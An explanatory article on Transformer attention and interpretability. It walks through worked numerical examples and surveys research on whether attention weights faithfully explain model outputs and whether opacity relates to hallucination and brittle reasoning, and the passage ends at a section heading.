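# Are Transformers Hard to Inspect, and Does That Cause Hallucination and Brittle Reasoning?

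## Attention, recurrence and what "opaque" means

A Transformer is a type of neural network in which each word of a text can draw information directly from other words, through an operation called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. At the time, the standard translation systems were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. Transformers now underlie most large language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

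People often call Transformers black boxes, and some blame that for two of their faults: they state falsehoods with confidence, and their reasoning can break down when a problem changes slightly. How far a person can understand what happens inside a Transformer is a separate question from whether the difficulty of understanding it is related to these errors, since a model could be very hard to understand and still rarely be wrong.

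### How a Transformer processes text

A language model predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original Transformer). Attention alone does not account for word order, so the original model adds a second vector that encodes each token's position.

From then on every position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer of the network reads these vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back in. If Attn(k) stands for what the attention part of layer k adds, and FF(k) for what its feed-forward part adds, then the stream after L layers is

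h(L) = h(0) + Attn(1) + FF(1) + … + Attn(L) + FF(L),

where h(0) is the vector at the start. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and whatever one layer writes stays available to all later ones unless some layer actively deletes it.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. An attention head, the unit that does the work, computes three shorter vectors from each position's running vector: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a file, and the value like the contents of the file. For a whole text at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, the formula is

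Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key by multiplying them number by number and summing, which gives one score per pair of positions. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the scores for one query become positive shares that add up to 1. These shares are the attention weights. The division by √d is there because long vectors tend to produce large scores. Large scores push softmax towards all-or-nothing weights, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training then gets almost no signal to learn from.

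In this example, an attention head with keys of length 4, so that √d = 2, processes the three tokens "Mary hurt herself". The query for "herself" is (2, 1, 0, 1). The numbers are invented, but a real head performs the same arithmetic.

| Source token | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (4, 0) |
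| hurt | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 2) |
| herself | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

The output for "herself" is the weighted sum of the values: 0.665 × (4, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 2) + 0.090 × (1, 1) = (2.75, 0.58). About two thirds of the weight falls on "Mary", the word that "herself" refers to. The head then converts this short vector to the length of the residual stream and adds the result to the stream at the position of "herself".

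The other two positions go through the same calculation at the same time. A model that writes from left to right blocks attention to later tokens, so "Mary" can draw only on itself, with a weight of 1. If the query for "hurt" is (1, 1, 0, 1), its scores for "Mary" and "hurt" are both 2 and the weights are 0.5 and 0.5. The full table of weights, one row per position, is the head's attention pattern:

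| | Mary | hurt | herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary draws on | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| hurt draws on | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| herself draws on | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

Each head produces one such table, and a model has many heads. The original Transformer ran eight in parallel in each attention layer, each with its own learned rules for making queries, keys and values. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers of 96 heads, so it produces 9,216 tables for every text it processes.

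The feed-forward part of the layer comes after the attention heads and works on each position separately. In the original design, it expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while the feed-forward parts often transform it and retrieve facts. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

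### The same words in a recurrent network

A recurrent network has no table of weights. It reads the tokens in order and carries what it has read in a state, a vector whose size stays the same however long the text is. Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024), in *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?*, write the update in one common modern form as

h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t,

where x_t is the vector for the current token, h_(t−1) is the old state, and A and B are tables of numbers that the network learns. Suppose that A halves everything in the old state and B lets the new token in unchanged. Let the tokens enter as the vectors that served as values above.

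| Token | Vector | Old state, halved | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (4, 0) |
| hurt | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| herself | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |

With these numbers, the state is (2, 2) after "hurt" and again after "herself", even though the network has read another word. The state alone doesn't show which part came from "Mary". Someone who has the text and the update rule can still work it out here, since two halvings shrink Mary's (4, 0) to (1, 0). Actual recurrent models are more complicated. The LSTM, a design from 1997, uses learned gates to control what the state keeps and drops, and the newer Mamba makes its updates depend on the current input, so the share of the past that survives varies from word to word. RWKV is another modern recurrent model, and hybrid models such as Jamba mix attention layers with recurrent ones.

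When a Transformer processes "herself", it still has a separate vector for "Mary" and reaches it in a single step, whereas a recurrent network has to preserve the information through every update in between. Huang and colleagues therefore call attention a lossless representation of the context and the recurrent state a compressed one. But attention requires more computation on long texts. For a text of n tokens and vectors of length d, the computation grows with n² × d in an attention layer and with n × d² in a recurrent layer, so attention requires more once n exceeds d.

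### Opacity and explanation

Opacity here means how hard it is for a person to work out, from a model's internals, why it gave an output. Suppose a model continues "Mary hurt herself" with "badly". Someone with the model's files can print every number used to compute that word and may still be unable to say why the word was not "again". A model can therefore be opaque even when nothing about it is secret. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls neural networks "structurally transparent" even though their inner workings elude understanding.

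The term "opaque" comes from the philosophy of science, where Paul Humphreys introduced it for computer simulations. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports a refinement by the philosopher Creel, who distinguishes knowing how an algorithm functions as a whole, knowing how the code realises it, and knowing how a particular run went. For a Transformer with published weights, people have the code and can log every run, but they lack an account of the algorithm that training produced. Humphreys later called this condition in neural networks "representational opacity", which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) takes to mean that nobody can tell how the model represents the thing it models.

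In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish the opacity of predictions, which concerns what a finished network has encoded, from the opacity of learning, which concerns how training produced that encoding. They argue that some of the opacity of learning may be irreducible, because sensitivity to the starting weights and training data is part of how networks learn. The dispute over attention is about finished networks, and irreducible opacity in training would not by itself make a finished network unreadable.

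In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation of a model's output plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model produced the output. In their example, a judge sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation cites prior convictions but the program relied on something else, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and may be worse than none.

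Human approval is therefore no test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and make better decisions, but the highlights would not show how the system works. A more relevant test is to erase the words that an explanation ranks as most important and see whether the output changes. Even this is a proxy, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies rest on different assumptions, so their verdicts vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful and propose grading explanations by how faithful they are. They also warn that a claim of being "inherently interpretable" must be verified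 like any other, and they use attention as one example.

### Hallucination and brittle reasoning

A closed-domain hallucination is an output that contradicts the text the model was given or adds something the text does not support. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) uses the example of a passage about plastic pollution harming marine life. When asked which harms the passage describes, a model answers that plastic disrupts recycling in cities. An open-domain hallucination is a false statement about the world presented as fact, for example, that the capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah or that Sarah Collins travelled to Mars in 2022.

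Researchers don't agree on what "hallucination" means. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the word first referred to translations unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any unsupported statement, even a true one. Some writers now want to reserve it for conflicts with the evidence a model was supposed to use and to treat factual accuracy separately. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts this usage. Others distinguish "faithfulness" hallucinations from "factuality" hallucinations, where "faithfulness" means agreement with the given text, not whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

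The distinction between closed-domain and open-domain errors matters when looking for causes. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues on statistical grounds that some open-domain errors should be expected. It notes that no clear argument of this kind exists for closed-domain errors, since one could in principle check each output against the source and discard the bad ones. Closed-domain errors are the natural place to look for any failures of attention itself, because the model had the right answer in its input and failed to retrieve or use it.

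Brittle reasoning succeeds on typical inputs and fails on small or irrelevant variations of them. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of long addition. The first digit of a sum can depend on a carry that runs through every other digit, so a model that often gets it right has probably learned some procedure for adding rather than memorised answers. Yet the same model gets other sums wrong, with no obvious pattern. One possible source of such failures is what Liu and colleagues named an attention glitch, a sporadic error in which attention retrieves the wrong item although the network can represent the right rule. Another is shortcut learning, described by Alansari and Luqman, in which a model learns to rely on a superficial cue, such as the word "not", that works on familiar data and misleads elsewhere.

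### Which design is harder to inspect?

The argument that attention is hard to inspect starts with the number of parts. A large Transformer has thousands of heads, each of which produces a separate pattern for every text, and it has no single state that an observer could follow from the first word to the last. Later heads also use the output of earlier ones. In the first layer, a weight on the position of "Mary" is a weight on the word "Mary". By the fortieth layer, earlier heads have added information from other positions to the vector there, so an observer can no longer tell from the weight which word mattered.

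The residual stream is crowded as well. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer Transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons (the individual units of the feed-forward parts) as the stream has dimensions to carry their results. They expect such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret. Size is an obstacle even when a model is fully understood. They reduced a Transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward parts to tables showing which word affects which prediction. A single table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to hold in mind.

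Defenders of attention reply that each weight belongs to an identifiable source position, whereas a recurrent state blends everything into the same few numbers. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and observed heads whose patterns seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence. The mathematics gives this some support. Researchers can separate where a head draws information from and what it copies, and study one while holding the other fixed. Because the layers add their outputs together, they can also split the final result into contributions from individual parts. For these reasons, Barez and colleagues consider Transformers particularly suitable for this kind of analysis. They list as open questions how recurrent states store information and how to trace cause and effect across their updates.

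Critics and defenders of attention are partly talking about different things. Critics count the parts, while defenders ask whether the parts can be cleanly separated, and a system can do badly on the first measure and well on the second. Whether a visible weight determines the output is a separate question that only tests that alter the weights can settle. Researchers developed most of their current tools on Transformers, so a recurrent model may look obscure mainly because fewer people have studied it. Modern recurrent language models also usually keep feed-forward layers, or something close to them. Elhage and colleagues had much less success interpreting these layers than attention heads, and replacing attention with recurrence would not make them less opaque.

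### Three ways opacity could be tied to errors

The most direct possibility is that overlapping features inside a model cause mistakes. A feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors that stands for a recognisable property, such as the colour blue or praise. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated properties, which makes them hard to interpret. If features overlap in this way, activating one might partly activate another, and the model might then assert something without grounds. To establish this, researchers would need to change internal values while the model runs and see whether the output depends on them. Reducing the overlap should reduce the errors when the training data, model size and general ability are held constant. A correlation would not be enough. A probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the internal vectors, might well find more overlap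 behind wrong answers simply because hard questions produce both.

One property of the architecture might instead produce both the opacity and the errors, without either causing the other. Softmax is a candidate, because it never gives a permitted position a weight of exactly zero. If the right token has a scaled score of 2 and all the others have 0, it receives 79% of the weight when there are two other tokens and less than 1% when there are a thousand, unless the model learns to produce larger scores. Weights spread this thinly are harder for a person to read, and they mix irrelevant material into the output. Liu and colleagues discuss this dilution as one mechanism behind attention glitches, and hypothesise that glitches account for some closed-domain hallucinations. Supporting this account would require proofs or controlled training runs in which the errors appear with attention and disappear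 without it, and a separate demonstration that the same property obstructs inspection. If the account is right, better tools for reading models would help to diagnose the errors, but only a change to the architecture or the training would remove them.

Finally, opacity might only keep people from finding and repairing errors, without helping to cause them. An opaque model would then leave training with as many faults as a readable one, but fewer of them would be fixed. One could test this by giving two teams the same faulty model, letting one look inside it while restricting the other to inputs and outputs, and comparing what they fix in the same time. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer "largely untested", and add that researchers can correctly locate a mechanism and still fail to control the behaviour it produces.

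Researchers can sometimes find the cause of a transformer's error by reading its weights, at least in small models. Elhage and colleagues did this with one-layer models. They found that an attention head which raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head stores where to look and what to predict in separate tables, which cannot represent all three words jointly. Because the cause of this error was legible, the example counts against the view that errors come from illegibility. Elhage and colleagues did not measure how much such errors hurt the models' performance, or whether larger models make them too.

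## Tests that change or remove attention weights

If an attention weight explains a model's output, changing the weight should change the output. Several researchers tested this in 2019, and their results started a dispute over whether attention counts as an explanation. The early experiments used text classifiers with one attention layer on top of a recurrent network, so their results may not apply to Transformers.

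### Swapping the weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models to classify texts, answer questions about a passage, and judge whether one sentence follows from another. The classification tasks included telling positive film reviews from negative ones and recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. In the main model, two LSTMs process the text in opposite directions and together produce one vector per word. A single attention layer then weights these vectors, adds them up and passes the sum to a classifier.

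Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how much the output would change if the word's input changed very slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of words alike and 0 when they agree and disagree equally often. They also ran the gradient comparison on a simpler model with no recurrence, in which a small layer processes each word's vector separately.

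| Task | Gradient, recurrent model | Gradient, simple model | Leave-one-out, recurrent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Sports posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Discharge summaries, diabetes | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Questions on CNN news | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Questions needing two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

Across all the tasks, the average agreement between attention and the gradient ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the recurrent model and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the simple one. Jain and Wallace do not treat either the gradient or leave-one-out as ground truth for importance, and they acknowledge that a long tail of irrelevant words adds noise to tau, the measure of agreement. But the same noise should have lowered the agreement between the gradient and leave-one-out, which generally agreed with each other much better than either did with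 attention.

They then shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times, keeping the rest of the trained model fixed, and took the median change in the output. For many texts this change was tiny, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for "adversarial" weights for each text, which differed as much as possible from the original weights while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between the two sets of weights by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the sets give weight to entirely different words. The divergence often came close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlight "waste" and the adversarial weights highlight "was", but the output is 0.01 with both.

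Summaries that the model classed as diabetes were an exception. A few words in them are almost decisive, and moving attention weight away from those words changed the output.

### Why recurrence makes the weights interchangeable

Jain and Wallace suspected the recurrent encoder. By the time the attention layer weights the vector at "waste", that vector may carry information from every other word in the review, and so may the vector at "was". Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, showed how this would make the weights irrelevant. The final classifier is linear and the weights add up to 1, so the score for the whole text is a weighted average of the scores that each position would get alone:

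score = w · (Σ αᵢhᵢ) + b = Σ αᵢ (w · hᵢ + b),

where hᵢ is the vector at position i, αᵢ is its weight, and w and b belong to the classifier. Take the review "a dreadful film", with invented scores. If the recurrent network has spread the verdict over all three positions, they might score −2.1, −2.0 and −1.9 alone, and then no choice of weights can take the total outside that range. If each position kept to its own word, the scores might be 0, −4 and 0, and moving the weight from "dreadful" to "film" would erase the verdict.

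In one example that Tutek and Šnajder plotted, an ordinary recurrent model predicted nearly the same probability from most single positions as from the whole text. They then retrained the models with a penalty that kept each hidden vector close to the vector of its own word. After this change, shuffling the attention weights on film reviews lowered the F1 score by 43 points, compared with 13 before. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, here out of 100.) Adding recurrent layers to the ordinary model reduced the drop from 13 points with one layer to 4 with two and 1 with three, though Tutek and Šnajder call these results preliminary.

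Their experiment also bears on whether opacity causes errors. The penalty made the weights matter far more to the output, but when the weights were not altered, F1 changed by only −1.2 to +0.5 points across five datasets for the main type of attention they tested. The models became easier to read but made about as many mistakes as before. These were small classifiers on ordinary test sets, so the result cannot settle whether opacity causes hallucination in large language models.

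### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank by importance the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of what information those vectors contain from other words. Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews on IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. To remove a vector, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1.

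Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item. But in models that attend to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per document, neither removal changed the decision in 84 to 90% of test documents.

Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time until the decision flipped. If the weights rank importance well, removing the items with the highest weights first should flip the decision early. This order flipped it sooner than random order, but often later than ordering by gradient. In every model with an encoder, gradient order flipped the decision sooner on at least 1.6 times as many documents as attention order did. Often a large fraction of the items had to be removed before the decision flipped, even in models that attend to hundreds of words and give most of them tiny weights.

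The encoder mattered here too. Decisions flipped much sooner when each vector carried context only from its near neighbours. With no encoder, they flipped sooner still, and attention ranked the items about as well as the gradient, or better.

A removal test can also understate importance. A question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic, so deleting one changes nothing even if the model used it. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the same problem with removing whole heads. If two heads do the same job, removing either has little effect, but removing both has a large one. This makes it harder to interpret an earlier finding they report, by Michel and colleagues, that most of the 144 heads in BERT, a Transformer Google released in 2018, could be removed one at a time with little effect.

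### The reply: an explanation need not be the only one

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the swapped weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them and searched for a new set for every text. An average film review in the data has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 numbers while keeping a single output steady. Finding such weights does not show that any trained model would produce them.

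"Attention is not not Explanation" first checks whether the models need attention. Giving every word the same weight lowered F1 (here out of 1) from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of two news tasks. The paper excludes both news tasks from its later tests because a model that does equally well without learned weights is a poor test of whether those weights explain anything. It also trains the standard model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. They hardly varied on single sentences from film reviews but varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, so the differences between standard and adversarial weights are less impressive for those patients.

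Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained a complete second model to match the first one's outputs while attending differently. On all four remaining tasks, the second model's attention weights diverged from the original's by more than 0.4 on average, out of a possible 0.69, while F1 stayed about the same. Alternative weights therefore exist in properly trained models. For a given change in output, however, the weights could not move as far as in the text-by-text search, which they believe considerably exaggerates how far weights can move.

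In their last test, they checked whether the alternative weights are equally good. They replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processes each word in isolation, and imposed weights on it from outside. The table gives the resulting F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
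| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped the simple network more than the weights that network learned itself. The adversarial weights did worse than equal weights on both film tasks, and matched the original weights only on the anaemia task, where a few words are enough to predict the answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the original weights contain information about which words matter. They add that attention can provide one of several possible explanations, so finding a second set of weights does not make the first one false.

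How easily a model can be trained to use different attention weights also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the adversarial training to question answering and sentence inference, but this did not produce different weights. Tutek and Šnajder doubt that the method can show much either way, because a second model trained to copy the first one's outputs, including its mistakes, will tend to rely on the same evidence. A large difference in weights may only mean that the second model picked other words that are just as relevant.

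The two sides' results are compatible. Weights can be a good guide to which words usually matter for a task even when a particular output did not depend on the weights. The shuffling results are harder to dismiss than the adversarial ones, because an adversarial search can find a rare combination of weights, while the median of 100 random shuffles reflects what typically happens. The shuffling results are strong evidence against treating the weights as a faithful explanation of a single output from these recurrent models.

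### Weight and vector size in Transformers

A Transformer has no recurrent encoder, but a weight can mislead there for other reasons. One is that a head multiplies each weight by a vector, and the vectors differ in length. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head at position i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O.

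Here xⱼ is the input vector at position j, W_V and b_V turn it into a value, and W_O maps the value to the dimension of the residual stream. They propose measuring the length of the whole contribution, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, instead of the weight αᵢⱼ alone. This is called the norm-based measure because "norm" is the mathematical term for a vector's length.

In the earlier example of "Mary hurt herself", the head gave "Mary" a weight of 0.665. Suppose the transformed vector for "Mary" were (0.2, 0) and those for the other two words were (0, 2) and (1, 1).

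| Source | Weight | Length of f(x) | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.665 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| hurt | 0.245 | 2.00 | 0.49 |
| herself | 0.090 | 1.41 | 0.13 |

"Mary" has two thirds of the weight and contributes about a quarter as much as "hurt".

Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that many heads give very large weights to the marker that separates two passages, although changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. The norm-based measure accounts for this because the separator's vector tended to be shorter when its weight was larger (a rank correlation of −0.69), which kept its contribution small. BERT also reduces the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors, and the weights barely reflect this. In a German-to-English translation model, the measure matched words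 to their translations more accurately than the weights did.

The measure still ignores direction. Two long vectors that point opposite ways cancel out in the sum, yet both score highly.

### Attention sinks

In models that write from left to right, the first token usually plays the separator's role. Heads give it a large share of their attention even when it carries no particular meaning, a pattern called an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found sinks throughout such models, including small ones, and traced them partly to softmax, which makes a head's weights add up to 1. The head must therefore put its weight somewhere even when no token is useful. When the researchers replaced softmax with an operation that doesn't require a fixed total, no sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters.

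Whether a token becomes a sink seems to depend more on its position than on the word itself. Models normally receive a special marker at the start of a text. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that without this marker, the token now in first place became a sink within two layers.

A sink usually contributes little for its weight. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compared value vectors in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, and found that the sink's vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times the median length in the same head. If the ratio is 0.1, a sink with 80% of the weight contributes a vector 0.08 times the median length, while the other tokens share 20% of the weight and can contribute up to 0.20 times the median length if their own vectors are of median length.

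The weight on a sink still has an effect, because it leaves less weight for the other tokens. In this example it reduces their contributions to a fifth of what they would be if they shared all the weight. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that this is useful because it limits how much information the layers blend together and makes the model less sensitive to small changes in the text. Sinks grow stronger in larger models and with training on longer texts. They also complicate removal tests, because deleting the sink and rescaling the remaining weights, as Serrano and Smith did with their items, would multiply every other contribution in this example by five.

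Researchers disagree about whether the sink's own small vector matters. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites both the view that a sink lets a head do nothing and the view that it encodes global information that shapes the output. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) supports the second view for models that handle several kinds of input, such as text, images and sound. Suppressing the sink did not improve these models' performance, but strengthening the part of each head's output that points in the sink's direction did. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the middle position that a sink strongly affects the computation only if its weight and value vector are both large.

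### Mixing across layers

To account for the information that earlier heads have already moved between positions, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a correction called attention rollout. It averages the heads in each layer into one table of weights W and allows for the fact that each position also keeps its own running vector:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I,

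where I is the table that gives each position a weight of 1 on itself. Multiplying the tables from the last layer down to the first,

rollout = A(L) × … × A(2) × A(1),

then adds up every path by which a word could have reached a position.

For a two-layer example, let the first layer have the pattern given earlier for "Mary hurt herself", and let "herself" put weights of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 on the three positions in the second layer. After averaging with I, these become 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55. The first-layer table, averaged in the same way, has these rows:

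| | Mary | hurt | herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| hurt | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| herself | 0.333 | 0.123 | 0.545 |

The rollout share of "Mary" is 0.05 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.55 × 0.333 = 0.33. The same sum gives 0.37 for "hurt" and 0.30 for "herself". The raw second-layer weight on "hurt" is eight times the weight on "Mary", but their rollout shares are nearly equal because the position of "hurt" already contained information from "Mary".

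Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer Transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a blank and ranked the words by how much this changed the output. The correlation with this ranking was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout.

Rollout, though only a partial view of the model's internals, also pointed to a likely cause of one error. In a sentence the model got wrong, rollout showed high attention to a plural noun that was not the verb's subject. Making that noun singular flipped the prediction, which supported this explanation.

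Rollout helped far less with a version of BERT trained on film-review sentiment, where the correlation with gradients rose only from 0.09 to 0.13. It always gives equal weight to the old vector and the new information, and it ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward layers. Abnar and Zuidema also warned that it would favour early tokens in models that write from left to right. *AtMan* (2023) tested a version of rollout on such a model, using a question-answering dataset. That version scored 23.1 out of 100 for precision, compared with 73.7 for AtMan's own method, which changes the attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the prediction. Researchers still use rollout, but *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) specifies that terms such as "information flow" refer to what the rollout table encodes, not to how the model's vectors change.

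### Evidence for or against the output

Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot distinguish words that support an output from words that count against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. They removed the input that an explanation ranked highest and checked whether the model's confidence in its answer fell. If the confidence rose, the input had counted against the answer it was supposed to explain.

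With raw attention weights, this happened in 31% of cases for Yelp reviews, 28% for news articles and 40% for questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, cut the rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. The tests covered nine explanation methods on recurrent, convolutional and Transformer models. The norm-based measure, which like raw attention weights cannot be negative, was among the worst. Removing an input can produce unnatural texts and images, so the researchers averaged over three ways of removing inputs.

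Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out mathematically why the methods differ. They analysed a text classifier with a single layer of attention, no feed-forward part and no residual stream. With one head, the gradient of the score with respect to the vector of token t is

αₜ [ W_Vᵀ w + (w · (vₜ − v̄) / √d) W_Kᵀ q ],

where vₜ is the token's value, v̄ is the weighted average of all the values, w is the final classifier, q is the query, d is the length of a key, and W_K and W_V are the tables that make keys and values. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing what the token supplies, and the second is the effect of changing how much attention it receives.

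Because αₜ multiplies the whole expression, a token with almost no weight has almost no gradient. This fits Jain and Wallace's finding that weights and gradients agreed better when the encoder was simple. But the terms in brackets determine the direction of the effect, and the weight contains no information about them.

They derived a similar result for LIME, a method that deletes random sets of words many times and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. For long texts, LIME's score for a word that occurs once is approximately

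1.5 × w · (αₜ vₜ − α′ₜ v′ₜ),

where α′ₜ and v′ₜ are the weight and value of the placeholder that replaces a deleted word. The token's own part is the weight times w · vₜ. If w · vₜ is 0, a weight of 0.6 adds nothing to the score, while a weight of 0.1 on a token with w · vₜ = −5 lowers it by 0.5. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME reveal more than attention weights do, although they consider no method entirely satisfactory. Their formulas do not directly extend to deep Transformers, where approximation errors can build up from layer to layer.

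In current language models, the prompt also influences the final words of an answer through the text the model has already written. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tested this on versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Its method traces influence from the prompt through the intermediate steps of an answer, instead of linking the final words directly to the prompt. Tested on two question sets with five basic ways of scoring influence, the method was more faithful in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. These tests compared ways of combining scores, so they do not show whether attention weights are better or worse than other scores. They suggest that any explanation that skips the intermediate steps, including one made from attention weights, will miss part of what determined the answer.

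### What a weight does establish

A near-zero attention weight shows only that a position contributes little through that head. The contribution of position j has length αⱼ‖f(xⱼ)‖, where αⱼ is the weight and f(xⱼ) is the transformed vector, so it cannot exceed the weight times the length of the longest transformed vector in that head. In one BERT head, Kobayashi and colleagues measured transformed vectors with lengths between 0.96 and 12.66, so a weight of 0.001 there limits the contribution to about 0.013.

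The limit also applies to groups of positions. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes that a head's output can never be longer than the weighted sum of its value vectors' lengths. A group's joint contribution is therefore at most its total weight times the length of its longest value vector. But small weights add up. If a thousand tokens each have a weight of 0.0005, together they hold half of the total weight. This is one reason Serrano and Smith sometimes had to remove so many items before a decision flipped.

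The bound covers only direct influence through one head. The same word may also affect the output through another head, or through a position that carries information about it from an earlier layer. Ruling out the word's influence requires showing that every such route is negligible. A short vector is not necessarily negligible, because it can change the output when the leading options are nearly tied.

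A large attention weight does not by itself show that a position affected the output. A head in the fortieth layer may put 90% of its attention on the value vector at the position of "Mary", but that vector may be too short to matter, may make the output less likely, or may consist mostly of information from other words. Only removing or replacing that contribution would show whether the answer depended on it. Explaining why the head selected that position would also require identifying the features that its query and key responded to.

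## Proofs that attention patterns need not show the algorithm

Shuffling tests can reveal that a trained model's attention weights are misleading. But when the task is judging film reviews, they don't tell us whether the attention pattern matches the right way to do it, because there is no agreed algorithm. Matching brackets does have a textbook algorithm, and researchers have proved which attention patterns are possible in a model that matches them perfectly.

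### Brackets and the stack

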